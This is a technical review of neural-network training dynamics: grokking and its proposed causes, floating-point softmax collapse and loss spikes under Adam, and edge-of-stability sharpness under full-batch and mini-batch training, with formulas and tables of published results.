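Sager and colleagues also found that weight decay is not always enough. Some of their networks used feedback alignment, which sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights instead of computing the true gradient. These networks fitted all the training data on addition modulo 31, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The proposed explanation is that the inexact signal keeps restoring weights that the training examples don't need and that decay would otherwise remove.

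### The size of the initial weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking by plotting the loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss is high for very small weights and low for all larger ones, so its curve looks like an L. The test loss is low only in a middle range, so its curve looks like a U. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data while its test loss is still high. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the middle range. Using this explanation, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

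Zhu and colleagues applied the same idea to a one-layer transformer that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied the usual initial weights by ten and set weight decay to 0.01. Accuracy on new reviews stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. On a larger set of business reviews, they also had to discard 90% of the data, because the delay disappeared with larger datasets. They describe the recipe as a slow version of modern training, with less data, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay.

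*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a related explanation in which weight decay is not essential. In lazy training, the hidden features hardly change and the network behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features. The network with the large output multiplier trained this way in the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced. A lazy network can fit its training data without learning anything useful about the task. If its features later start to change, it may find the general solution. Kumar and colleagues expect a delay when the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough for eventual generalization but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

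Neither explanation covers every case. Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that avoids the rounding problem, and their networks then grokked without weight decay while their weights grew substantially, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden features to change. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, carefully tuned the size of the initial weights on modular addition and still saw a delay. The size of the weights affects the delay in many setups, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear.

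### How the inputs encode the numbers

Most grokking experiments use one-hot inputs. Modulo 113, each number is a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. A pair of numbers takes up 226 entries, and each number has its own entries, which makes individual pairs easy to memorize.

Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without weight decay. The task was still addition modulo 113, so the delay in the usual experiment can't come from modular addition itself. They attribute the change to the shorter input, which makes the data harder to memorize. Miller and colleagues produced grokking by doing roughly the reverse, adding input dimensions that carried irrelevant information.

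Xu and colleagues compared four codes for the numbers on 25% of the same table. One-hot inputs and general-purpose text embeddings from an OpenAI model both led to delayed generalization. With ordinary binary digits, the network improved steadily on the test examples. With a code made of sines and cosines, which is close to what successful networks learn for themselves, it memorized and generalized at the same time. They conclude that the delay disappears when the code contains information relevant to the task.

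The random codes of Prieto and colleagues are a counterexample, because they identify each number but contain no other information about it. A short code isn't always enough, though. Xu and colleagues found that binary digits did not remove the delay for modular multiplication, so the length and content of the code probably both matter.

A network can also get suitable input embeddings from another network. Xu and colleagues trained a small model until it was partly successful, then used its learned embeddings to initialize a larger model, which generalized with almost no delay.

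### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models also take one-hot inputs, with a separate symbol for each token. The larger difference from toy experiments is that pretraining rarely repeats data. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on five-digit addition. When every update used new random examples, training and test loss were the same throughout, because the network almost never saw the same pair twice. With 700 fixed examples, the network grokked. Two other tasks gave the same result, with 512 fixed examples each.

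The usual definition of grokking therefore hardly applies to single-pass training. A model that hasn't seen an example before can't have memorized it, and its loss on fresh training data already measures generalization. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining have had to define it differently.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted it as grokking when benchmark performance improved after the loss on related training texts had settled.

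They found what they call local grokking, but not the original pattern, in which a model memorizes most of its data and later improves on most test questions at once. They grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and benchmark questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then matched groups with similar content. In the matched groups they show, benchmark performance improved after the training loss had levelled off.

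This is weak evidence for a delay like the one in modular arithmetic. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a model can "memorize" a text before seeing it, as they acknowledge, because the text is easy to predict. Solving a mathematics problem is also harder than predicting the next word of a mathematical text, so it would not be surprising if the model learned to do it later. Because they grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, each group was bound to show a rise in accuracy around that time.

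Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize that study for lacking a held-out set and for its fine-tuning step, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. Their own definition of grokking uses training and test questions of the same kind. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text and tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A pair counted as seen if the key phrase of either sentence ("this sketch" or "this sketches") appeared word for word in the training text. They counted it as grokking when accuracy reached 80% later on unseen pairs than on seen ones.

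In the main experiments, with 60 million weights, the lag was between 100 and 900 updates for five types of grammar. Random divisions of the sentence pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. However, phrases that occur in web text probably also contain more common words, which could itself make them easier, and the random divisions do not control for that.

The five types also can't show how common such a lag is. The benchmark has 67 sets of sentence pairs, and Muckatira and colleagues removed those that the models learned too early or not well enough, along with those that did not suit the method. Six sets remained. One of them had no lag, and they dropped it from the main analysis.

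Even where the lag occurs, it is quite different from the one Power and colleagues reported. The models had already seen the grammatical rules behind the unseen pairs in other sentences. Their training loss was also still falling smoothly, so they had not fitted their data and then stalled. A delay of a few hundred updates under these conditions suggests that familiar phrases help early in training, but it does not support the claim that networks normally spend a long time memorizing before they generalize.

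## Loss spikes and stalled learning caused by floating-point rounding

Prieto and colleagues argued that networks without weight decay fail to generalize from small datasets because of floating-point rounding in the softmax. The rounding sets part of the gradient to zero, and learning stops. In 2026, two other groups traced a series of sudden jumps in the training loss to the same rounding error. Earlier work had attributed these jumps to Adam.

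### How rounding removes part of the gradient

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. If a program adds less than half of that gap to 1, the result rounds back to 1. This is called an absorption error, and it affects only sums of numbers with very different sizes. Float32 can store a number like $10^{-8}$ on its own, because its range extends down to about $10^{-38}$.

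The softmax contains such a sum. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the others, which prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the correct class $c$ has the largest logit, its term in the denominator is then $e^0 = 1$. The terms of the wrong classes add up to $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ measures how far the correct logit is ahead:

$$m = y_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{y_j}, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

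The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $p_c - 1$ for the correct logit and $p_j$ for each wrong one. In exact arithmetic these gradients sum to zero. But once the correct logit's margin $m$ is large enough, the computer rounds $1 + e^{-m}$ to 1. The loss and the correct-class gradient then become exactly zero, while the wrong-class gradients stay nonzero because the program computes them as small numbers without adding 1. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

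*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The true gradients are about $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ for the first logit and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for each of the others. Standard float32 code returns 0 for the first gradient and the right values for the other two.

A common figure for the margin at which this happens is $23 \ln 2$, or about 16, which comes from using the whole gap above 1 instead of half of it. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the exact value for a format with $b$ significant bits, which is $b \ln 2$:

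| Number format | Significant bits | Margin at collapse | Total probability of the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ |

### Generalization that stops partway

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded how many training examples had collapsed at each epoch. With a large enough training set, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped improving when collapse set in. The improvement stopped later, and at a higher accuracy, when they computed the softmax in float64, and it stopped earlier in float16. Only the number format differed between these runs, which is good evidence that rounding ended the improvement. However, networks trained on 40% of the addition table never began to generalize, even in float64.

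Their replacement for the softmax, StableMax, uses a function that grows much more slowly than the exponential. It gives each class the probability $s(y_i)/\sum_j s(y_j)$, where

$$s(y) = \begin{cases} y + 1 & \text{if } y \ge 0, \\ \dfrac{1}{1-y} & \text{if } y < 0. \end{cases}$$

With two classes and logits $a$ and $-a$, the ordinary softmax collapses in float32 once $a$ passes 8.3, whereas with StableMax $a$ would have to reach about 4,095. StableMax produced grokking when the model was trained on 40% of the table, where switching to float64 had not been enough.

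This result isolates the effect of rounding less well than the comparison of number formats does, because StableMax would change the gradients even with exact arithmetic. StableMax is also a poor general replacement for the softmax. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%. On a language-modelling test, the right token was among the model's top five guesses 51.9% of the time, down from 60.5% with the softmax.

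In another test, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was generalizing and removed the correct-class gradient from epoch 6,000 onward, and learning stopped. The missing gradient may not be the only reason, because they removed it by multiplying the correct logit by zero, which also changes the softmax denominator and therefore the other gradients.

### Why the logits grow so large

A network reaches a margin as extreme as 16.6 only after training for a long time on data that is easy to memorize. Most grokking experiments use one-hot inputs, which make memorization easy (the 14-bit codes made it harder). The logits must also keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly. Prieto and colleagues attribute this growth to what they call naive loss minimization.

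At that stage, multiplying every logit by the same number above 1 lowers the loss without changing any prediction, and the network can do this simply by enlarging its weights. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms,

$$f(k\theta; x) = k^L f(\theta; x)$$

for any $k > 0$, so making all the weights 1% larger in a three-layer network makes the logits about 3% larger. Prieto and colleagues compared the direction of the updates with the direction of the weights after memorization. In the output layers the cosine similarity reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the updates did nothing but scale the weights up.

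To test whether this growth delays generalization, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta \cdot \nabla L}{\theta \cdot \theta}\, \theta.$$

With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates, without first memorizing the training data. Weight decay opposes the same growth, which would explain why it reliably produces grokking.

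Large logits can slow generalization even when nothing rounds to zero. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, rescaled the weights after every update to hold their overall size constant. When that size was 15% larger, networks took 3.4 times as long to generalize on addition modulo 59 and 97. Truong then kept the larger weights but divided the logits by a constant to restore their original scale before computing the loss. This removed 83% of the extra time modulo 59 and 89% modulo 97, and the time to memorize hardly changed. These runs were in a range without softmax collapse, so although rounding can explain why some networks stop learning, the delay in those that do generalize has at least one other cause.

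### Periodic spikes under Adam

Some networks generalize without weight decay, and their training loss often spikes repeatedly along the way. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, studied these spikes in a two-layer transformer that learned modular division with Adam. The transformer fitted its training data after about 300 updates. Later, the size of its last layer's weights began to alternate between rapid growth and plateaus. Each plateau began with a spike in the training loss, and accuracy on held-out examples typically rose at about the same time.

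Thilak and colleagues found the same cycle in image classifiers, some trained on only 200 images with full-batch updates. It occurred with the adaptive optimizers Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with SGD. Without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost only when these spikes began. Thilak and colleagues interpreted the cycle as a "surprising and useful inductive bias" of these optimizers, meaning a built-in tendency toward certain solutions. They suggested that the weights grow until the loss surface becomes too curved for Adam's steps, which then push the network into a different region.

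Their main evidence for the benefit was an experiment with Adam's $\epsilon$, the small constant in the denominator of the update. Raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ removed the spikes, and the network then failed to generalize even after 500,000 updates. But a larger $\epsilon$ also shrinks late updates directly. With $\eta = 0.001$ and a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$, the update is 0.0005 at the default $\epsilon$ and only 0.000001 at the larger one. Prieto and colleagues found that a large $\epsilon$ can stop learning in this way before any collapse. The larger $\epsilon$ could therefore have prevented both the spikes and the generalization, even if the spikes did not help the network generalize.

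Thilak and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory, and that weight decay produced comparable generalization faster and without clear spikes.

### A feedback loop in the last layer

Nanda and colleagues had already suspected that rounding was involved. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the weights in float32 and computing only the loss in float64, and the spikes disappeared. Changing the number format would not remove curvature in the true loss surface, so this is strong evidence against the original explanation that curvature caused the spikes.

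Their own explanation starts from the zero-sum rule that softmax collapse breaks. Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, called features, and let $W_k$ be the classifier's weights for class $k$, so that the logit is $y_k = W_k \cdot h$. The gradient for $W_k$ is the gradient for $y_k$ times $h$. In exact arithmetic these gradients sum to zero over the $K$ classes, so the average $\bar W$ of the classifier's weights never changes. After collapse, they sum to $r h$, where $r$ is the total probability of the wrong classes. If every example in a balanced batch has collapsed and $\bar h$ is the average feature vector, plain gradient descent changes the classifier mean by

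$$\Delta \bar W = -\frac{\eta r}{K}\, \bar h.$$

The gradient for the features also gains a term, $r \bar W$. If the earlier layers can move the features freely, the feature mean changes by

$$\Delta \bar h = -\eta r\, \bar W.$$

ReLU features are never negative, so $\bar h$ starts out clearly different from zero, and $\bar W$ begins to move in the opposite direction. Subtracting each mean from the other then makes both longer. Solving the two equations together shows that both eventually grow by a factor of $1 + \eta r/\sqrt{K}$ per update. Liu and colleagues call this growth numerical feature inflation.

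The factor is tiny at an ordinary learning rate. With $\eta = 0.001$, ten classes and $r$ at the float32 threshold of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the means would take about 37 billion updates to double. But Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, and when these are far below $\epsilon$, its effective learning rate approaches $\eta/\epsilon = 100{,}000$. At that rate the means would double in under 400 updates. SGD does not divide by gradient size, which is probably why Thilak and colleagues saw no spikes with it.

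The growth eventually ends the collapse that caused it. Examples near a class boundary have a larger $r$, so their features move faster than those of others in the same class. The features within each class spread out, and the margin of some examples falls back below the threshold. Their correct-class gradient then jumps from zero to about $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, while Adam's running averages still reflect the much smaller earlier gradients.

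Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step for a single weight with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. They take $3 \times 10^{-9}$ as the gradient before the spike:

$$m = (0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 119) \times 10^{-9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.95 \times 3^2 + 0.05 \times 119^2} \times 10^{-9} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}.$$

(Here $m$ is Adam's average gradient, as in its update rule, and not the margin.) With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the update is

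$$0.001 \times \frac{1.5 \times 10^{-8}}{2.7 \times 10^{-8} + 10^{-8}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

This matches the classifier's measured updates, which clustered sharply around $\pm 4 \times 10^{-4}$ at the spike. The predictions became almost random because so many weights moved this far at once.

The estimate doesn't explain the size of the jump, though. The average update was about $10^{-5}$ just before the spike, so it grew about 40-fold. A steady gradient of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ would already produce an update of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, so by this calculation the update should less than double. The figures would fit if a typical weight had a gradient closer to $10^{-10}$ before the spike, because the same formula then gives an update of $10^{-5}$ before the spike and $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ during it.

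### Breaking the loop

The explanation predicts which changes should stop the spikes, and Liu and colleagues tried several:

| Change | Spikes |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean from the logit gradients, so that they sum to zero again | Disappear |
| Batch normalization directly before the classifier | Disappear |
| Batch normalization only in earlier layers | Remain |
| Layer normalization directly before the classifier | Start sooner |
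| Adam's $\epsilon$ raised to $10^{-6}$ | Become rarer |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ raised to $10^{-5}$ | Disappear |
| All logits kept within 100 of the largest | Remain |

Batch normalization removes $\bar h$ by subtracting each feature's mean over the batch. Layer normalization rescales each example separately and leaves the shared direction in place. The limit on the logits rules out another kind of numerical error, underflow, in which a number is too small for float32 to store.

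The spike did not require Adam. When Liu and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss had reached exactly zero, the loss spiked at about the same epoch as with Adam. Unlike Adam, gradient descent never recovered.

Loss spikes can have causes other than rounding. In a very narrow network, switching to float64 removed the late spikes but not the early ones, which came from curvature. The forum post *the slingshot helps with learning* describes similar spikes with a loss function whose true gradient is zero once the network fits its data.

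On the image dataset CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four architectures: a fully connected network, a vision transformer, and the convolutional network VGG11 with and without batch normalization. Another convolutional network, ResNet18, had none. Its $r$ kept falling quickly, whereas in the other architectures for which $r$ was plotted, it fell slowly or stalled before a spike. If $r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the two means grow only polynomially. These results fit the theory, but a stricter test would be to slow the fall of $r$ in ResNet18 and check whether spikes appear.

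### A repaired cross-entropy function

Computing the loss in float64 only moves the threshold from 16.6 to 36.7. In October 2026, Barron and colleagues removed it by rewriting the correct-class gradient:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but the right side keeps $e^{-m}$ in the numerator, where rounding can't absorb it. The gradients sum to zero again, and the spikes disappeared in the paper's float32 experiments.

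The repair also makes it possible to test whether the spikes help. On addition modulo 31 with $\lambda = 1$, standard float32 cross-entropy spiked repeatedly and ended at an average test accuracy of 94%, while the repaired version reached 100% and generalized faster with all five seeds. On $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, the first spike in the standard version cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the repaired version rose smoothly to 85%.

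In experiments by Thilak and by Liu, test accuracy on modular division rose at each loss spike. Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes help when a network has layer normalization before its output and no weight decay. Each spike then enlarges the weights, so later updates are smaller relative to them, much as if the learning rate had been lowered. This may not be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues switched layer normalization off in their main transformer experiments on modular division. The benefit depends on the setup and is not a general property of adaptive optimizers.

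Weight decay did not prevent the spikes in the modulo-31 task, although Liu and colleagues expected it to keep margins below the threshold. Barron and colleagues trace this to Adam's default $\epsilon$. Late in training, the gradients shrink roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. Once they fall below $\epsilon$, Adam's steps shrink too, until weight decay balances them at a margin of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ this margin is 18.4, just above the float32 threshold of 16.6. For $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ it is 16.1, just below the threshold, and training with standard cross-entropy settles without spiking. The spikes in this setup therefore depend on the combination of two defaults, float32 and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

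Barron and colleagues also compared the repaired function with the earlier remedies at three values of $\epsilon$. These are the average test accuracies modulo 31, over three to five seeds:

| Loss | $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired cross-entropy, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Standard cross-entropy, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
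| Standard cross-entropy, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Gradients forced to sum to zero, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

Differences of a few points are within the variation between seeds, but the zero-sum method's failure is too large to explain that way. The method subtracts the mean gradient so that the logit gradients sum to zero, which removes the spikes. But with 31 classes, the correct logit gets only 1/31 of the gradient it should have. The unbalanced sum therefore causes the spikes, and the missing gradient causes the stalled learning.

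The rounding error is easy to detect automatically. Maaz wrote a short test that feeds random logits to the softmax and checks whether the derivatives of each probability sum to zero. In float64 it soon found a failure at logits of 0 and 37, just beyond the threshold. The same test found an error in the first published code for the fix, which returned invalid gradients when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity. Such logits are routine in transformers, where a mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and said the error was not in the version they used for their results.

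They also found a related rounding error in distillation, where a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. They gave a student the same weights as its teacher, so the true gradient was zero. But standard code computes the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways, which left a tiny gradient that Adam amplified. In bfloat16, the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy.

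### Mini-batches and language models

Barron and colleagues note that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training. With full-batch Adam and no weight decay, Liu and colleagues found spikes on CIFAR-10 whether they used 200 images or all 50,000, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason extreme margins are uncommon. Mini-batches made more of a difference, because their noise makes it unlikely that all examples collapse at once.

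Partial collapse can still affect training. When Liu and colleagues trained VGG11 with mini-batches of 256 images, about half the examples had collapsed after a million updates. The rest kept Adam's averages from shrinking too far, so there was no spike. But the feature mean and the logits grew rapidly late in training, and removing either $\bar W$ or $\bar h$ slowed the growth of the weights considerably.

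They also trained a language model with 110 million weights on web text, without weight decay. At each update, about 4,000 of the 131,072 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of fixed phrases, such as "example.org" or the "first name" and "last name" of a web form. After 100,000 updates, the mean logit was 183 when the loss was computed in float32 and 498 when it was computed in float64. Higher precision therefore increased logit growth here, whereas it had reduced it in the image classifiers.

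Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to word frequencies. Some tokens are far more common than others, so $\bar W$ can become large even without rounding error. The features of common tokens and the classifier's weights then reinforce each other in the same direction. Rounding pushes the two means in opposite directions, which partly limits this growth. Removing $\bar W$ stabilized the logits, which supports the role of the mean but doesn't directly test the proposed effect of rounding.

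The same experiments cast doubt on an earlier small-scale result. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two large-model failures in small transformers, one of which was a drift of the logits toward minus infinity. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce this drift in models with 19 million and 150 million weights, either in their own code or in the public code on which the original experiments were based. In their language models, the logits drifted upward instead. They suspect that the difference comes from an unreported detail or from how the original software handles number formats on Google's chips.

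## Full-batch training and the edge of stability

Under full-batch gradient descent, the loss around a network's weights usually becomes more sharply curved until the curvature reaches a limit that depends on the learning rate and stays there. With mini-batches, the same measure of curvature settles below that limit, sometimes far below.

### Why the limit is 2/η

The simplest curved loss is a parabola with one weight $x$ and its minimum at zero:

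$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} a x^2.$$

The curvature is the second derivative, $a$. The gradient is $ax$, so an update of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1 - \eta a)\, x_t.$$

Each update multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a$ is the curvature. If $a$ is larger than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, and the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, landing further away each time. With $\eta = 0.01$, the curvature limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5 and the weight converges quickly. At 210, it is −1.1, and 50 updates multiply the distance by about 117.

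In a network with many weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. Sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, formally the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, even if all other directions are stable.

### Sharpness under full-batch training

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so training could behave differently at the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run, which they call progressive sharpening. At $\eta = 0.01$, it rose to the limit of 200. The weights then oscillated along the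 sharpest direction, a little further each time, and the loss spiked about 215 updates later.

The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite many short rises. On a parabola, the swings would have kept growing. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it in many architectures, including a small transformer trained on text.

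To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they reduced it partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped near 300.

Training can be very slow if the sharpness has to stay below the limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on all of CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a learning rate that kept the sharpness below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 updates. At $\eta = 0.16$, where the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 updates.

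Even with full batches, sharpness rises much less in wide or shallow networks and on easy datasets. With cross-entropy, it often falls near the end of training because the loss flattens as the margins grow.

Cohen and colleagues noted that hardly anyone trains networks with full-batch gradient descent, and wrote that their precise description "only applies to full-batch gradient descent". With SGD, the sharpness did not always settle at any value. They suspected a looser version of the effect, because SGD also seemed to adapt to its settings. Its updates sometimes raised the expected loss, while smaller steps from the same point would have consistently lowered it.

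### What sits at the limit with mini-batches

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under SGD the sharpness levels off below $2/\eta$, and that smaller batches give lower levels. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, measured these levels on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\eta = 0.01$, where the limit is 200:

| Network | Full batch | Mini-batches of 50 |
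|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 |

Andreyev and Beneventano identified another quantity that does settle at $2/\eta$, which they call batch sharpness:

$$\text{batch sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\lVert g_B \rVert^2\right]}.$$

Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a mini-batch $B$, and $\mathbb{E}_B$ averages over all possible mini-batches. The ratio measures how curved the loss on a mini-batch is in the direction that mini-batch moves the weights.

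The limit for this quantity is also $2/\eta$. One SGD step changes the loss on its own mini-batch by about

$$-\eta \lVert g_B \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B^\top H_B\, g_B.$$

On average over mini-batches, this change is negative when batch sharpness is below $2/\eta$ and positive when it is above.

Sharpness and batch sharpness can differ even in a very simple model. Suppose a model has two weights and two training examples, and the loss on each example depends on a different weight, with a curvature of 200. The full-batch loss is the average of the two, so its curvature is 100 in every direction. At $\eta = 0.01$, full-batch gradient descent multiplies both weights by $1 - 1 = 0$ and reaches the minimum in one update. SGD with one example at a time multiplies the chosen weight by $1 - 2 = -1$, which only flips its sign, and any larger learning rate would make SGD diverge. The sharpness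 here is 100, but the batch sharpness is 200.

In the experiments by Andreyev and Beneventano, batch sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, whatever the batch size.

### Telling noise from instability

A quantity that equals $2/\eta$ doesn't prove that curvature is limiting training, because SGD also oscillates when each mini-batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. Andreyev and Beneventano call these noise-driven oscillations type 1 and the curvature-driven ones type 2.

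They illustrate type 1 with a single number $x$ that has to match two targets, 1 and −1. Each update uses one target at random, so $x$ never settles at the best compromise, zero. In the long run its typical distance from zero is $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$, which is 0.23 at $\eta = 0.1$. The curvature is 1, far below the limit of 20.

Replacing the mini-batch Hessian in the numerator of batch sharpness with the full-batch Hessian, and the denominator with the squared full-batch gradient, gives a ratio that equals $2/\eta$ whenever training oscillates steadily. In the same example, this ratio is exactly 20 when both parts are averaged over time. A researcher who plotted it might conclude that training had reached the edge of stability, when it had only reached a noisy equilibrium.

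Andreyev and Beneventano therefore tell the two types apart by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch during training. Noise-driven oscillations get somewhat larger and settle again. In the example, doubling $\eta$ to 0.2 increases the typical distance from 0.23 to 0.33. If curvature is the limit, the loss spikes and the weights move to a flatter region before they settle. Andreyev and Beneventano call this a catapult.

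In their networks, catapults occurred only if they made the change after batch sharpness had reached $2/\eta$. Shrinking the batch is the more telling test because it does not change the full-batch loss or its sharpness. If full-batch sharpness set the limit, shrinking the batch should not have caused a catapult, since full-batch sharpness was below $2/\eta$ both before and after.

### Why sharpness stops lower

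Liao and colleagues explain the lower sharpness by extending an earlier theory of full-batch training. In that theory, swings along the sharpest direction push the weights toward flatter regions, and the push grows with the square of the swing's size. Progressive sharpening pushes them toward sharper regions, and the two effects balance at a certain average swing size.

Mini-batch noise supplies part of this swing. For the average size to stay constant, the swings must shrink slightly between one push of noise and the next, which requires a sharpness below $2/\eta$. Under several simplifying assumptions, the difference is

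$$\Delta S = \frac{\eta\, k\, \sigma^2}{4s},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, $k$ is the strength of the flattening effect and $s$ is the rate of progressive sharpening. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) also derives a downward shift from mini-batch noise, using equations for the average motion of the weights.

The noise variance is inversely proportional to the batch size $b$, so the theory predicts a gap proportional to $b^{-1}$. Liao and colleagues measured $b^{-1.27}$ for batches of 50 to 1,000 images, while Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law. The results may differ partly because Liao and colleagues measured the gap from the full-batch value of 207.8, and Andreyev and Beneventano measured it from $2/\eta$. With 1,000 images per batch, the sharpness was 207.4, so the gap is 0.4 by the first definition and −7.4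 by the second.

The mechanism is also disputed. The formula depends only on the strength of the noise, so adding random noise to full-batch gradients should lower the sharpness too. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments with added noise, the sharpness settled below $2/\eta$, as it did with SGD, only when the noise came from reweighting the training examples, which also varies the curvature from step to step. Gaussian noise did not have this effect. However, their closest Gaussian imitation matched the noise separately for each network weight, which does not guarantee the right strength along the sharpest direction.

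### Momentum has opposite effects

Momentum replaces the gradient in each update with a running sum of past gradients, shrinking older ones by a factor $\beta$ per step. With full batches, it raises the sharpness limit to $2(1+\beta)/\eta$, which could suggest that momentum lets training tolerate more curvature.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the opposite with small batches, where batch sharpness settled near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$. These are the levels for $\eta = 0.01$:

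| Training | No momentum | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Large or full batches | 200 | 380 |
| Small batches | 200 | 20 |

For training on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, a "small" batch meant 16 images or fewer. A wide transition lies between the two extremes and includes much of the usual training on CIFAR-10.

The small-batch level can be interpreted as the limit for a larger, effective learning rate. With $\beta = 0.9$, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum, so the effective learning rate is $\eta/(1-\beta) = 0.1$ and the limit is 20. Andreyev and colleagues also raised $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.95 in the middle of a run with batches of 16, which triggered a catapult. With full batches, the same change would have raised the limit.

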